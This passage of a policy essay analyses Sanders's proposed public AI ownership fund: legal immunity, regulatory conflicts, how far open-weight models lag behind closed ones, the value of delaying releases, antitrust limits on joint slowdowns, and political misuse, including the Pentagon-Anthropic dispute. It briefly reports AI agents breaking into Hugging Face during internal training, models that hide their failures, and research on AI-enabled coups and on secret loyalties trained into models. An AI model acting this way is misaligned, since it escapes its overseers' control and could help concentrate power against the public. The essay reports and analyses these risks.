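Congress had neither approved nor stopped the deals by the summer. In July it was considering an amendment to the Defense Production Act that would formally let the president take stakes. The former Pentagon official supports government stakes for national security, but wants Congress to define when officials may take them and to outlaw conflicts of interest. The Senate Banking Committee (2025) published a letter to Lutnick objecting that the government had invested in Intel "without any conditions or safeguards" for workers and taxpayers. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who has questioned the investment, is in line to chair that committee when Democrats take over the Senate in January.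 She could then hold hearings and subpoena witnesses, possibly including the company officials and civil servants who took the calls.

### Whom Sanders's fund would answer to

A statute would authorize Sanders's fund, which would avoid the main argument in the Intel case. But the immunity clause in the bill's U.S. Senate text would make other suits harder, because it bars any "liability or challenge" on the ground that a director or board advanced the fund's goals.

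| Who objects | Against the developer | Against the fund's directors | Against the commission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A victim of a cyberattack that used the model | Can sue, but must prove fault or a defect | Unlikely, since directors rarely owe outsiders a duty | Probably barred as a policy choice |
| A user who says the model censors her | Contract or consumer law only | Little chance | A constitutional claim, if she can prove that it gave the order |
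| A co-owner who lost money from a delay | Little chance | Barred if the delay served one of the goals | Uncertain, and probably no damages |
| A citizen who thinks the fund tolerates too much risk | None | None | Probably none |

The word "challenge" seems to rule out court orders as well as damages. Under ordinary Delaware law, a co-owner might get a judge to block an unfair contract even if no director had to pay. Under the bill, a fund that made a chipmaker sell cheaply to a struggling developer could defend the sale by saying it was protecting jobs. American Action Forum, which opposes the bill, reads the immunity as also covering private directors who vote with the fund's directors.

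The immunity does not clearly protect the company from a lawsuit by the victim of a cyberattack, because the victim would be alleging negligence. The company might still argue that its board released the model early to promote fair competition, and that the bill therefore bars any challenge to the decision. Congress could rule out this argument by stating that the immunity does not affect claims by people the company has injured.

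Citizens would be the fund's beneficiaries but would not hold its shares, so they could not sue as shareholders. They also have no right under the bill to enforce the bill's goals. Under *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), a court can order an agency to take an overdue step only if the law requires that specific step, and a duty to promote public safety is too general. Citizens would have to rely on Congress and elections. The quarterly record of votes would help them, but it would not show what officials told chief executives by phone. Agencies must already disclose private contacts about cases in formal hearings, and Congress could apply a similar rule to the fund.

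### An owner with a reason to be lenient

Quartz reports that Warren objects to government stakes because owning part of OpenAI or Anthropic would give Washington a strong incentive to rescue the company in a crisis and to go easy on safety regulation until then. Huddleston and DeHaven reach the same conclusion from a free-market perspective. They expect regulators to hesitate before enforcing a rule that would lower the value of a company the government partly owns, and procurement offices to favor that company.

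Huddleston and DeHaven offer only a prediction, but Konisky and Teodoro's finding that public power plants and hospitals received lighter fines is consistent with it. The argument about rescues is weaker. The government rescued AIG and General Motors before it owned any of either, because it feared what their collapse would do to the economy. It might have the same fear about a large AI developer whether or not it held shares. A stake would add a financial reason for a rescue and make a collapse somewhat more embarrassing politically. Sanders's bill bans rescues, but Congress could still pay for one with money from outside the fund.

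Defenders of public ownership reply that governments can contain the conflict through disclosure and by assigning ownership and regulation to different bodies. The most widely accepted standard is the guidelines on state-owned companies that the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted in 2005 and revised in 2015 and 2024. Under these guidelines, governments should publish why they own a company and what they expect from it. One body should manage the shares and answer to parliament, separately from the officials who regulate the market. State companies should disclose as much as listed ones, and competitors and creditors should be able to go to court if the state violates their rights.

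The guidelines are not binding, so nobody could sue the United States for ignoring them. They are also aimed at state-controlled companies, so a 5% non-voting stake in OpenAI would fall outside them. Separating the state's roles as owner and regulator can work, as France's shutdown of the Tricastin reactors shows, but it can also fail, as it did when the Norwegian regulator was patient with Equinor. Sanders's two bills would also separate the roles, but his fund's commission would be part of the Treasury, whose secretary chairs the council that watches for threats to the financial system. A crash in AI shares would be one of those threats, so the commission would need protection from the secretary as well as from the companies.

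A more basic difficulty is that the OECD wants governments to stay out of the daily management of companies they own, but the case for public control depends on directors who can stop a particular model. The commission could partly reconcile the two by publishing a standing instruction and leaving its directors to apply it. The instruction might, for example, require them to vote against releasing any model that has failed a specified test for deception. Citizens could read it, Congress could question the commissioners about it, and investors would know what to expect. It would work much like a regulation, but would apply only to the companies the fund owned.

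## What happens to developers the fund does not own

A standing instruction to vote against deceptive models would apply only at companies whose boards the fund could influence. Other developers could release similar models, and customers and criminals could use those instead. The fund's gain from making some developers careful depends on how far behind the others are and on how the harm happens.

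### Who would stay outside

The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 4 November 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that when Moonshot introduced the model in October, it scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. It also overtook Chinese models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek. Congress could demand shares from Moonshot as a condition of selling in the United States, but Moonshot could refuse, and Americans could still download its models.

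American open-weight models are a problem as well. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. A fund that owned half of Amazon's AI business might stop the next version, but it could not recall the weights already published.

Sanders's tax would not apply to start-ups with AI sales below its $200 million threshold, or to laboratories that sell nothing. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, announced in 2024 that it would offer no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. A laboratory like that could reach the frontier without owing the public any shares. Engineers who disliked the fund's caution could move to one, much as OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft in 2023. The Act has a rule against companies that go abroad to escape the tax, but it could not stop founders from starting companies abroad.

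### How far behind the followers are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at the level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

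The 93-day figure overstates how long a cautious leader could wait, because it includes 29 days after Kimi's release in which no better open-weight model appeared. When Moonshot published the weights, the gap was 64 days, so if Anthropic had held back Fable 5.1 for three months, Kimi would have been available first. In Raschka's other examples, the gap at release ranges from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 175 for Ergo. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January at four months on its own index.

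The gap is wider in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a 16 October finding that it was six to seven months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

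All these figures compare public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A month may also bring more progress than it used to. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures on how well its models predict text before their final training. Since early 2026 the error has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025.

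### What a delay gains

Suppose a developer that the fund controls has finished a model that would help criminals hack companies. A rival outside the fund will release an equally capable model *g* months after the planned release date. Each month in which criminals can use such a model does harm worth *H*. If the fund delays its developer by *d* months, criminals get the capability after *d* months or *g* months, whichever is shorter, so the delay avoids harm worth

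*H* × min(*d*, *g*).

The rival may depend on the leader, though. Developers can train a model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation, but this is hard to do when nobody can use the better model. If a fraction *k* of the leader's delay also holds up the rival, the rival releases its model after *g* + *kd* months, and the delay avoids harm worth *H* × min(*d*, *g* + *kd*). Every month of the delay then avoids harm as long as *d* is no more than *g* / (1 − *k*).

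The table assumes harm of $2 billion a month.

| Delay | Rival's gap | Part of the delay that also slows the rival | Who releases first | Harm avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | 3 months | None | The fund's developer | $4 billion |
| 6 months | 3 months | None | The rival, after 3 months | $6 billion |
| 6 months | 3 months | Half | Both, after 6 months | $12 billion |
| 6 months | 6.5 months (as in hacking) | None | The fund's developer | $12 billion |

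In the second row, the last three months of delay protect nobody and only let the rival release first, with safeguards that may be worse. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or biology tasks with dangerous uses that testers gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Observers disagree about how much a delay slows the followers. American developers accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models, and some critics conclude that Chinese progress would stall without distillation. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese commentary on the Kimi release, disagrees because Moonshot improved its model after American companies had strengthened their defenses against copying. Moonshot credits its earlier K3 model's gains to original design work. The Kimi release suggests that *k* is well below 1, but it is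 not conclusive, since Moonshot may have collected data before the defenses improved.

Delaying a release helps only if defenders use the time to repair their software, which was the purpose of Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview. The repairs also have to reach users. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3, a downloadable model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received them. A fund that delayed a release would therefore do best to give defenders early access and plan the release for around the time it expected a rival to catch up.

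Deception differs from hacking because a model that hides its failures mainly hurts the people who rely on it. Suppose the fund's developer has 10 million customers, and one million switch to an equally deceptive rival while the developer repairs its model. The repair still protects the other nine million, even if the rival releases first.

### Danger inside the laboratory

Delaying a release does not prevent harm that happens before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's internal training and tests. A developer that postponed a launch but kept using the model internally would face the same risk for longer.

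Owning only some of the developers helps against accidents like this in proportion to how many the fund owns. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance a year of letting a dangerous model escape. The chance of at least one escape is 4.9%. If the fund made three of them cut their risk to 0.1% and the other two changed nothing, the overall chance would fall to 2.3%.

A pause in development is riskier than better security because the careful developer loses its lead. Suppose work on the most advanced model carries a 0.2% monthly chance of catastrophe when a careful developer leads and 0.6% when a careless one does, and that less advanced work is harmless. If the careful developer pauses when a careless rival is three months behind, the pause avoids 0.2 percentage points of risk a month until the rival catches up, or 0.6 points in total. After that, the rival leads, and each further month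 adds 0.4 points compared with no pause, so the benefit is gone four and a half months after the pause began.

That calculation assumes researchers learn nothing during the pause. A longer pause could be worthwhile if they found a way to make later work safer. The pauses developers have announced are far shorter than three months. OpenAI's lasted two weeks in August and 11 days in September. Anthropic's chief executive revealed on 30 November that it had delayed training too (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). By that calculation, a fund could have ordered pauses like OpenAI's without giving an open-weight rival the lead, although other closed developers would have gained ground.

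### Who takes the business that careful firms give up

Fried and Reiter worry that "unguarded" firms will rush to take the business that guarded ones give up. A fund with stakes in all the large American developers would weaken this effect within the United States. Suppose delaying a model costs Anthropic $3 billion in profit, and $2 billion of that goes to OpenAI. An investor who owned half of Anthropic and none of OpenAI would lose $1.5 billion. A fund that owned half of both would get $1 billion back through OpenAI, so it would lose $500 million. If the customers went to Moonshot instead, the fund would lose the full $1.5 billion. The fund would therefore be most reluctant to delay a model when the model's closest rivals were foreign, which is also when the delay would gain the least time.

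Owners could also offer Beijing a deal in which American developers wait if Chinese ones do. A single company cannot make that offer because it does not control its rivals, but a government with the power to stop every large American release could. A licensing law would give it that power without shares. The Chinese government has ways of keeping its side of such a deal, including 1% stakes with board rights in units of some large technology companies, such as ByteDance.

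A fund could also press its companies to pay for safety research and publish the results for free. OpenAI had already recommended that leading laboratories agree on safety principles and share research. Free methods would help a lagging developer that wanted to be careful but could not afford the research. They would have little effect on a developer that was content to have a model that refuses nothing, and anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove the safeguards.

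Norms can spread between companies without a common owner. *Who Can Say No?* describes how Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access in September and OpenAI committed to do the same. But seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Companies seem more willing to copy a practice that requires them to give up some privacy than one that requires them to give up their competitive position.

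### Attempts at a common limit

In the autumn of 2026, developers looked for a way to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially at the suggestion of the company that was winning. A common slowdown could preserve the leader's advantage, which gives the other developers a reason to refuse.

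On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement. Companies may lawfully decide to slow down separately, even while watching each other, and since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) competitors have been free to lobby together for laws that would restrict them all. If the companies did agree, safety would be a poor defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led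 to dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Common ownership by a fund would probably not protect the companies, because courts treat a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary as one company but are unlikely to extend this to rivals that are each half privately owned.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that in November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a measure on which companies could base limits. The better a model predicts text, the lower its perplexity. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of four. Each company would commit not to go below a given score until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Separate commitments should carry less antitrust risk than a joint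 one. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, although he acknowledged that they would help competitors see where the company stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A fund's directors could check compliance at the companies it owned.

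On the same day, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation. Four days later, his colleague Kaplan published Anthropic's scores in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that perplexity is a weak limit because it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that it does not measure.

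Some evidence supports his objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast (range 35% to 75%) as the best open-weight models overall. If closed models behave the same way, which he considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

### Rules, chip controls and treaties

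Other instruments stop at some of the same borders as a fund, but in different places.

| Developer or model | Public fund | American regulation | Chip export controls | Treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large American developers | Yes | Yes | Only their chip purchases for use abroad | Through American law |
| Start-ups and laboratories without sales | No | Yes, if the law counts computing power instead of revenue | No | Through American law |
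| Chinese laboratories | No | Only their business in the United States | Can slow them | If China joins |
| Weights already downloaded | No | Only the companies and people who use them | No | No |

Regulation's advantage over a fund is clearest at home. A law that applied to every training run above a certain size would cover a laboratory that had never sold anything, and an engineer who changed employers would still be working under it. A regulator can also influence foreign developers by controlling access to its market. The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, so the AI Office could order Moonshot to withdraw a dangerous model there. But the office could not erase copies people already had or supervise a training run in Beijing.

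The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In the delay model, these export controls increase the gap *g*, so if they lengthened a rival's gap from three months to six, a fund could usefully delay its own developer for twice as long. The gap in hacking ability has narrowed while the controls have been in force, but it might have narrowed faster without them. The controls don't affect models that followers have already trained, and they give China a reason to make its own chips.

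Only a treaty could limit development in both the United States and China. *Who Can Say No?* reports that Amodei considers ambitious global agreements unlikely and thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how much democracies can slow down. It also cites a 1987 precedent, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors from each country visit the other's missile sites. A fund's directors could open American data centers to foreign inspectors, but Congress could also require that by law. Either way, China would have to open its own. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of noticing a large training run, which needs many chips and a lot of electricity. They would have little chance of finding a finished model, because even the three trillion parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro fit on one large hard drive.

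## From safety oversight to political direction

If a fund could make every large American developer wait for a safety test, officials could also use it to seek favors unrelated to safety. They might want a chatbot to stop giving an answer they dislike, or want a model for a military use that its developer refuses to allow. David Sacks raised this fear from the right, but it applies to any president who inherits the shares.

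### How a small request succeeds

Sanders's commission would serve five unranked goals, so its members could justify almost any request. They could describe pressure to hire fewer foreign engineers as protecting workers, and pressure to soften a chatbot's account of a war as protecting public safety. They could apply this pressure without a vote. A commissioner could raise the matter with a director who hopes to keep his seat, and the director could mention it to a chief executive who needs his support for the next budget. The company would then have no order to challenge in court.

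Suppose the government asks a developer to change its chatbot's answers on one subject, which would cost the company $5 million in lost business. If the chief executive sees a 5% chance that refusing will cost the company a $400 million government contract, the expected loss from refusing is $20 million, so she agrees. The government can make that threat without owning shares, but as an owner it could also threaten her job, a loss she would bear personally.

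Huddleston and DeHaven expect presidents to describe such pressure as stewardship of the public's investment. They also worry that a stake could give the government access to user data it could not otherwise obtain. R Street argues that political interference matters more in AI than in cars or aircraft, because people increasingly rely on AI to form their beliefs. Interference is also harder to notice in a chatbot than in a car, because users may never know that the chatbot has stopped mentioning something.

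### One percent of ByteDance

The Chinese state holds stakes of about 1%, which officials call special management shares, in units of several large internet companies. A 2013 reform plan presented such shares as a way for the state to give up majority ownership of media companies without losing all control, but the state later bought into companies that were already private.

The internet regulator and the finance ministry set up the China Internet Investment Fund, and in April 2020 one of the fund's companies bought a 1% stake from the social network Weibo. The fund has since invested in more than 40 technology companies, including the AI developer SenseTime, according to Oman Observer's *China's golden tech grab*. Most of these appear to be ordinary investments, but the fund or its affiliates took seats on at least two boards, Weibo's and ByteDance's. The ByteDance stake dates from April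 2021, according to the corporate-data company Sayari (2026). In January 2023 an entity under the same fund bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary, which appointed a new director. Two people involved said the regulator wanted tighter control over content on Alibaba's video site and web browser, NZ Herald reported.

According to press accounts of the ByteDance unit's charter, the state's shareholder chooses one of three directors. That director has a say in strategy, investment, senior appointments and what the company's Chinese platforms publish. A single director cannot win a vote alone, so the state appointee's influence probably depends on the regulator behind the appointment.

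The effect of the shares is hard to establish. Chinese company records do not label these arrangements, so Sayari looks for clues such as a 1% holding and an unknown officer suddenly appearing. The state also had great power over the companies before it held shares. In 2018, three years before it had a stake in ByteDance, regulators closed the company's popular joke app, and ByteDance's founder apologized publicly and promised to hire thousands more content reviewers. Any censorship on its platforms after 2021 might have happened without the shares. The Chinese case shows that a state can write editorial influence into a company's charter for very little money, but it is weak evidence that the shares made the companies more obedient.

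### A steel plant in Illinois

The U.S. Steel golden share is a better test of what a special share adds, because the government used it within months. Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune that the share was a condition for approving Nippon Steel's $14.1 billion takeover. The share never expires, and it lets the government veto moving the headquarters, cutting Nippon's promised $11 billion investment, transferring jobs abroad, buying competing businesses, and the "closure or idling" of existing plants.

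In September 2025 U.S. Steel told workers at its Granite City plant in Illinois that it would stop processing steel slabs there in November but planned to keep paying them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned the chief executive, Dave Burritt, that the administration would not allow this, and the company reversed its decision on 19 September, according to AIST's *Trump Uses ‘Golden Share’ to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025). The White House said it had acted through "the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", Transport Topics reported. The government apparently never had to use its veto. No court considered whether a plant counts as idle if it has no steel to process but still pays its workers.

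Opinions differ on whether this was an abuse. R Street objects that the government forced the company to keep an unprofitable plant open. But Nippon had accepted a government veto over plant closures, and it had promised to maintain Granite City until 2027, according to CBT News. Nikki Budzinski, a Democratic member of Congress from the area, celebrated the reversal as a victory for steelworkers. The government had justified the share on national security grounds but used it to protect jobs in a particular town, an outcome both parties liked.

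*White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, defends the golden share. It argues that a golden share, unlike a conventional agreement with fixed limits, starts a continuing dialogue in which a company can persuade officials not to use their veto. Critics would call this dialogue informal pressure. The comment also concludes that courts could do little about the share, because the president decides what threatens national security and the law bars judges from reviewing that finding. An AI golden share that covered "national security" in general would be just as hard to challenge in court.

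### Fuel prices before an election

Brazil is a clearer example of a state using its shares for electoral advantage. The federal government holds most of the votes in Petrobras, the national oil company, and in the early 2010s the finance minister chaired its board. The government wanted to hold down inflation, so Petrobras sold imported fuel for less than it had paid. Its refining division lost about 40 billion reais (roughly $20 billion) in 2012 and 2013. Petrobras raised fuel prices eleven days after President Dilma Rousseff won reelection on 26 October 2014.

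Brazil then tried to prevent this from happening again. A 2016 law restricted political appointments to state companies and required the government to publicly define any task it gave them on terms that a private company would refuse. Petrobras also changed its bylaws so that the government would have to compensate it for such tasks. These rules had some effect. In March and June 2022, an election year, Petrobras raised fuel prices against the wishes of President Jair Bolsonaro.

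But Bolsonaro could still replace Petrobras's managers. The company lost three chief executives between February 2021 and June 2022 in disputes over fuel prices. Under the fourth chief executive, it cut gasoline prices four times before the first round of the October election. World oil prices were also falling, so the company might have made some of these cuts anyway. The case suggests that rules about what an owner may order have limited value if the owner can keep replacing managers until one agrees.

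### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government put far greater pressure on Anthropic, in which it owned no stake. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed:

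- On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.
- On 26 February Amodei refused publicly.
- On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.
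- On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation, which rested on a four-page memorandum by his under secretary Emil Michael.
- On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court |
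| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's and Hegseth's orders, and the label under a defense procurement law | The label under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| First ruling | 26 March: the judge blocked the measures | 8 April: the court refused to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Later | Still in force in late September | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

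The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. The Pentagon had originally claimed that Anthropic could tamper with Claude inside military systems, but it backed away from that claim after evidence showed that the company had no access to those systems. Its remaining argument was that officials could no longer trust a company that criticized them in the press.

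The appeals court majority gave the Pentagon more latitude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop the model performing tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

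*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably rehear the case, because that court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Whether shares would have ended the resistance

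Huddleston and DeHaven ask how the dispute would have gone if the government had been a large shareholder as well as a customer. At a listed company with no trust or foundation, a fund with half the votes could usually have chosen the whole board. That board could have replaced the chief executive and dropped both restrictions within days. It also would not have sued the government, and without the lawsuits the public would probably not have seen Michael's emails or his memorandum.

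Anthropic's structure would have been harder to overcome. Sanders's bill would have given the fund three of Anthropic's seven board seats, so the four directors chosen by the trust could have kept the restrictions. With a golden share that carried a veto over releases, officials could not have forced Anthropic to sign a contract, but they could have held up its next model until it did.

The opposite reading is that the government has little use for shares because it can already put this kind of pressure on AI companies without them. It threatened to commandeer Claude, cut the company off from federal customers and tried to cut it off from military contractors. Trump later ordered the Fable model shut down, also without a stake. On this view, people who fear political control of AI should worry about emergency powers and procurement law, and a public fund would change little.

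That reading is right about the government's power to punish, but the punishment did not make Anthropic accept the terms. The company lost government business, fought in court, and still listed on the stock market in November. The Pentagon turned to OpenAI, which announced its own deal within hours of the break. Ownership would matter most when the government wants something from one particular company, or wants it without a public fight, and less when another supplier is willing to provide it.

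The dispute also poses a problem for advocates of public control, who assume that a public owner would be more careful than a company's managers. Here the managers wanted limits on what they considered unsafe uses, and elected officials wanted the limits removed. AFPI, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, makes a democratic argument for the officials' position. It says a supplier to the military should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations", because voters can hold officials, but not a company, responsible for a war. Wilkins and Tucker use similar reasoning to argue that the public should own AI. Anyone who accepts this reasoning has to accept that the public's representatives may sometimes vote for less caution.

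### Helping a leader seize power

Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons would also help a leader who wanted to stay in office illegally. In the 2025 paper *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove a longstanding obstacle to seizing power, the need for many people to cooperate. The 1991 coup attempt by Soviet hardliners failed partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. A leader whose AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials would not need their cooperation.

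Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader. Someone could train a secret loyalty into a model that others then trust and deploy widely. Or a small group could have sole access to powerful AI abilities, such as hacking or weapons design. The threat could come from the head of a company as well as the head of a government.

A public fund would reduce the danger from a chief executive, because its directors could ask who had access to the strongest internal models and insist that outsiders test those models for hidden loyalties. But it would increase the danger from a president, who could use the fund to influence every large developer at once. Today a president who wanted a model with a hidden loyalty would need a company's managers to cooperate, and a refusal by one company might alert the others.

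The paper's remedies include training models to refuse to help with a coup, publishing the rules that govern how models behave, auditing for secret loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the most capable systems. The appeals court's ruling makes training models to refuse harder. The majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions could make it unreliable for military operations, so the Pentagon could argue that a model trained to refuse unlawful orders is also a supply chain risk. Yet such training may be the only protection that lasts after delivery. Lin found that Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude and has no technical means to enforce its terms there.

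Nobody has tried a coup of this kind. The argument depends on AI replacing most of the people whose cooperation a coup requires, and on how many developers the leader controls. If a fund held half of each American developer above the tax threshold, the leader would control nearly all of them.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves of independence

Sanders's fund bill would protect commissioners from dismissal without cause, in the same terms Congress had used for members of the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026, eleven days after he introduced the bill, the Supreme Court struck down the protection for FTC members.

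In March 2025, Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, writing that their service was "inconsistent with my administration’s priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*. The Court upheld the dismissals 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the precedent behind independent agencies, and held that Congress may not give removal protection to the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, according to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026).

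Chief Justice John Roberts left some exceptions, writing that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power" and citing the Tax Court and the Federal Reserve's board (McGraw Hill, *Trump v. Slaughter Supreme Court Ruling Explained*, 2026). In *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four against letting the president remove a Federal Reserve governor while her case continued (DLA Piper, 2026).

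The argument that Sanders's commission belongs with the exceptions looks weak. The commission's defenders could say that the Court counted the FTC's power to file civil suits for the United States as executive, whereas the commission would mostly vote shares, as a private investor does. But the commission would sit inside the Treasury, manage federal property, and pursue policy goals that Congress had written into law, and it would lack the Federal Reserve's long history as a central bank. A court would probably strike down the commissioners' protection from dismissal and leave the rest of the law in place. The fund would then keep its votes, and the president could dismiss the people who cast them.

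The bill's limit of four commissioners from any party would not help much, because it does not require the president to fill the other seats. The FTC has five seats, and after the dismissals it had two members, both from the president's party, according to National Law Review. A president could dismiss the three commissioners from the opposing party and let the remaining four vote half the shares of the American AI industry. If Congress required a quorum of five, the same dismissals would stop the commission from voting and return control to the private owners. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum this way in January 2025.

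Regulators face the same problem. The *Slaughter* dissent listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies whose leaders the president could now dismiss, and the head of the AI department in Sanders's other bill would presumably also serve at the president's pleasure. After the ruling, independence is therefore little reason to prefer regulation to public ownership. Unlike a public shareholder, though, a regulator has to defend its orders in court.

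### Limits that do not depend on who is commissioner

Nominee lists remain partly useful after *Slaughter*. The congressional lists in Sanders's bill could keep out an unqualified loyalist, but presidents of both parties have objected that binding lists intrude on their appointment power. A president who disliked every name could leave the seat empty, and could dismiss a commissioner chosen from a list as easily as any other.

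Limiting the fund's votes to safety would help only if the law defined safety narrowly. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over whether a ban on autonomous weapons was a safety precaution or interference in military policy. An official could call a chatbot unsafe for spreading what he considered misinformation. Congress could tie the votes to events that outsiders can check, such as a model exceeding a published threshold for hacking ability or failing a deception test run by a body that owns no shares. It could also let the fund vote to delay a release but never to order one or to change what a model tells its users.

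Even then, officials could trade a delay for a favor, as Lutnick used the unspoken threat of a veto to save a steel plant. Limiting each delay to 60 days and requiring officials to publish their reasons would make the threat of delay less useful. On the remaining matters, such as hiring, contracts and the choice of chief executive, the fund could vote its shares in the same proportions as the other shareholders. The fund would then lose the power to dismiss a reckless manager, which is part of what advocates want, but Petrobras shows how easily politicians can use that power for their own ends.

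Published instructions have a mixed record. Brazil's rules made it harder for the government to set fuel prices quietly, until Bolsonaro installed a chief executive he preferred. In an AI company, published instructions would let employees or reporters notice a director voting against them, but would not reveal a phone call from the White House. A law could require the fund's directors to record every contact with the White House about a company and send the record to members of both parties on congressional committees, with criminal penalties for omissions.

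Courts worked better in Anthropic's case than many would have predicted, since a judge blocked the government's measures 17 days after the company sued. The court had a formal designation and a written record to examine, and the company was willing to sue. A dispute over a half-public developer might involve neither a formal record nor a company willing to sue. Congress could let private shareholders, employees and users sue over any instruction from the fund that falls outside its safety powers, but Sanders's bill would instead give immunity to directors who pursue the fund's goals.

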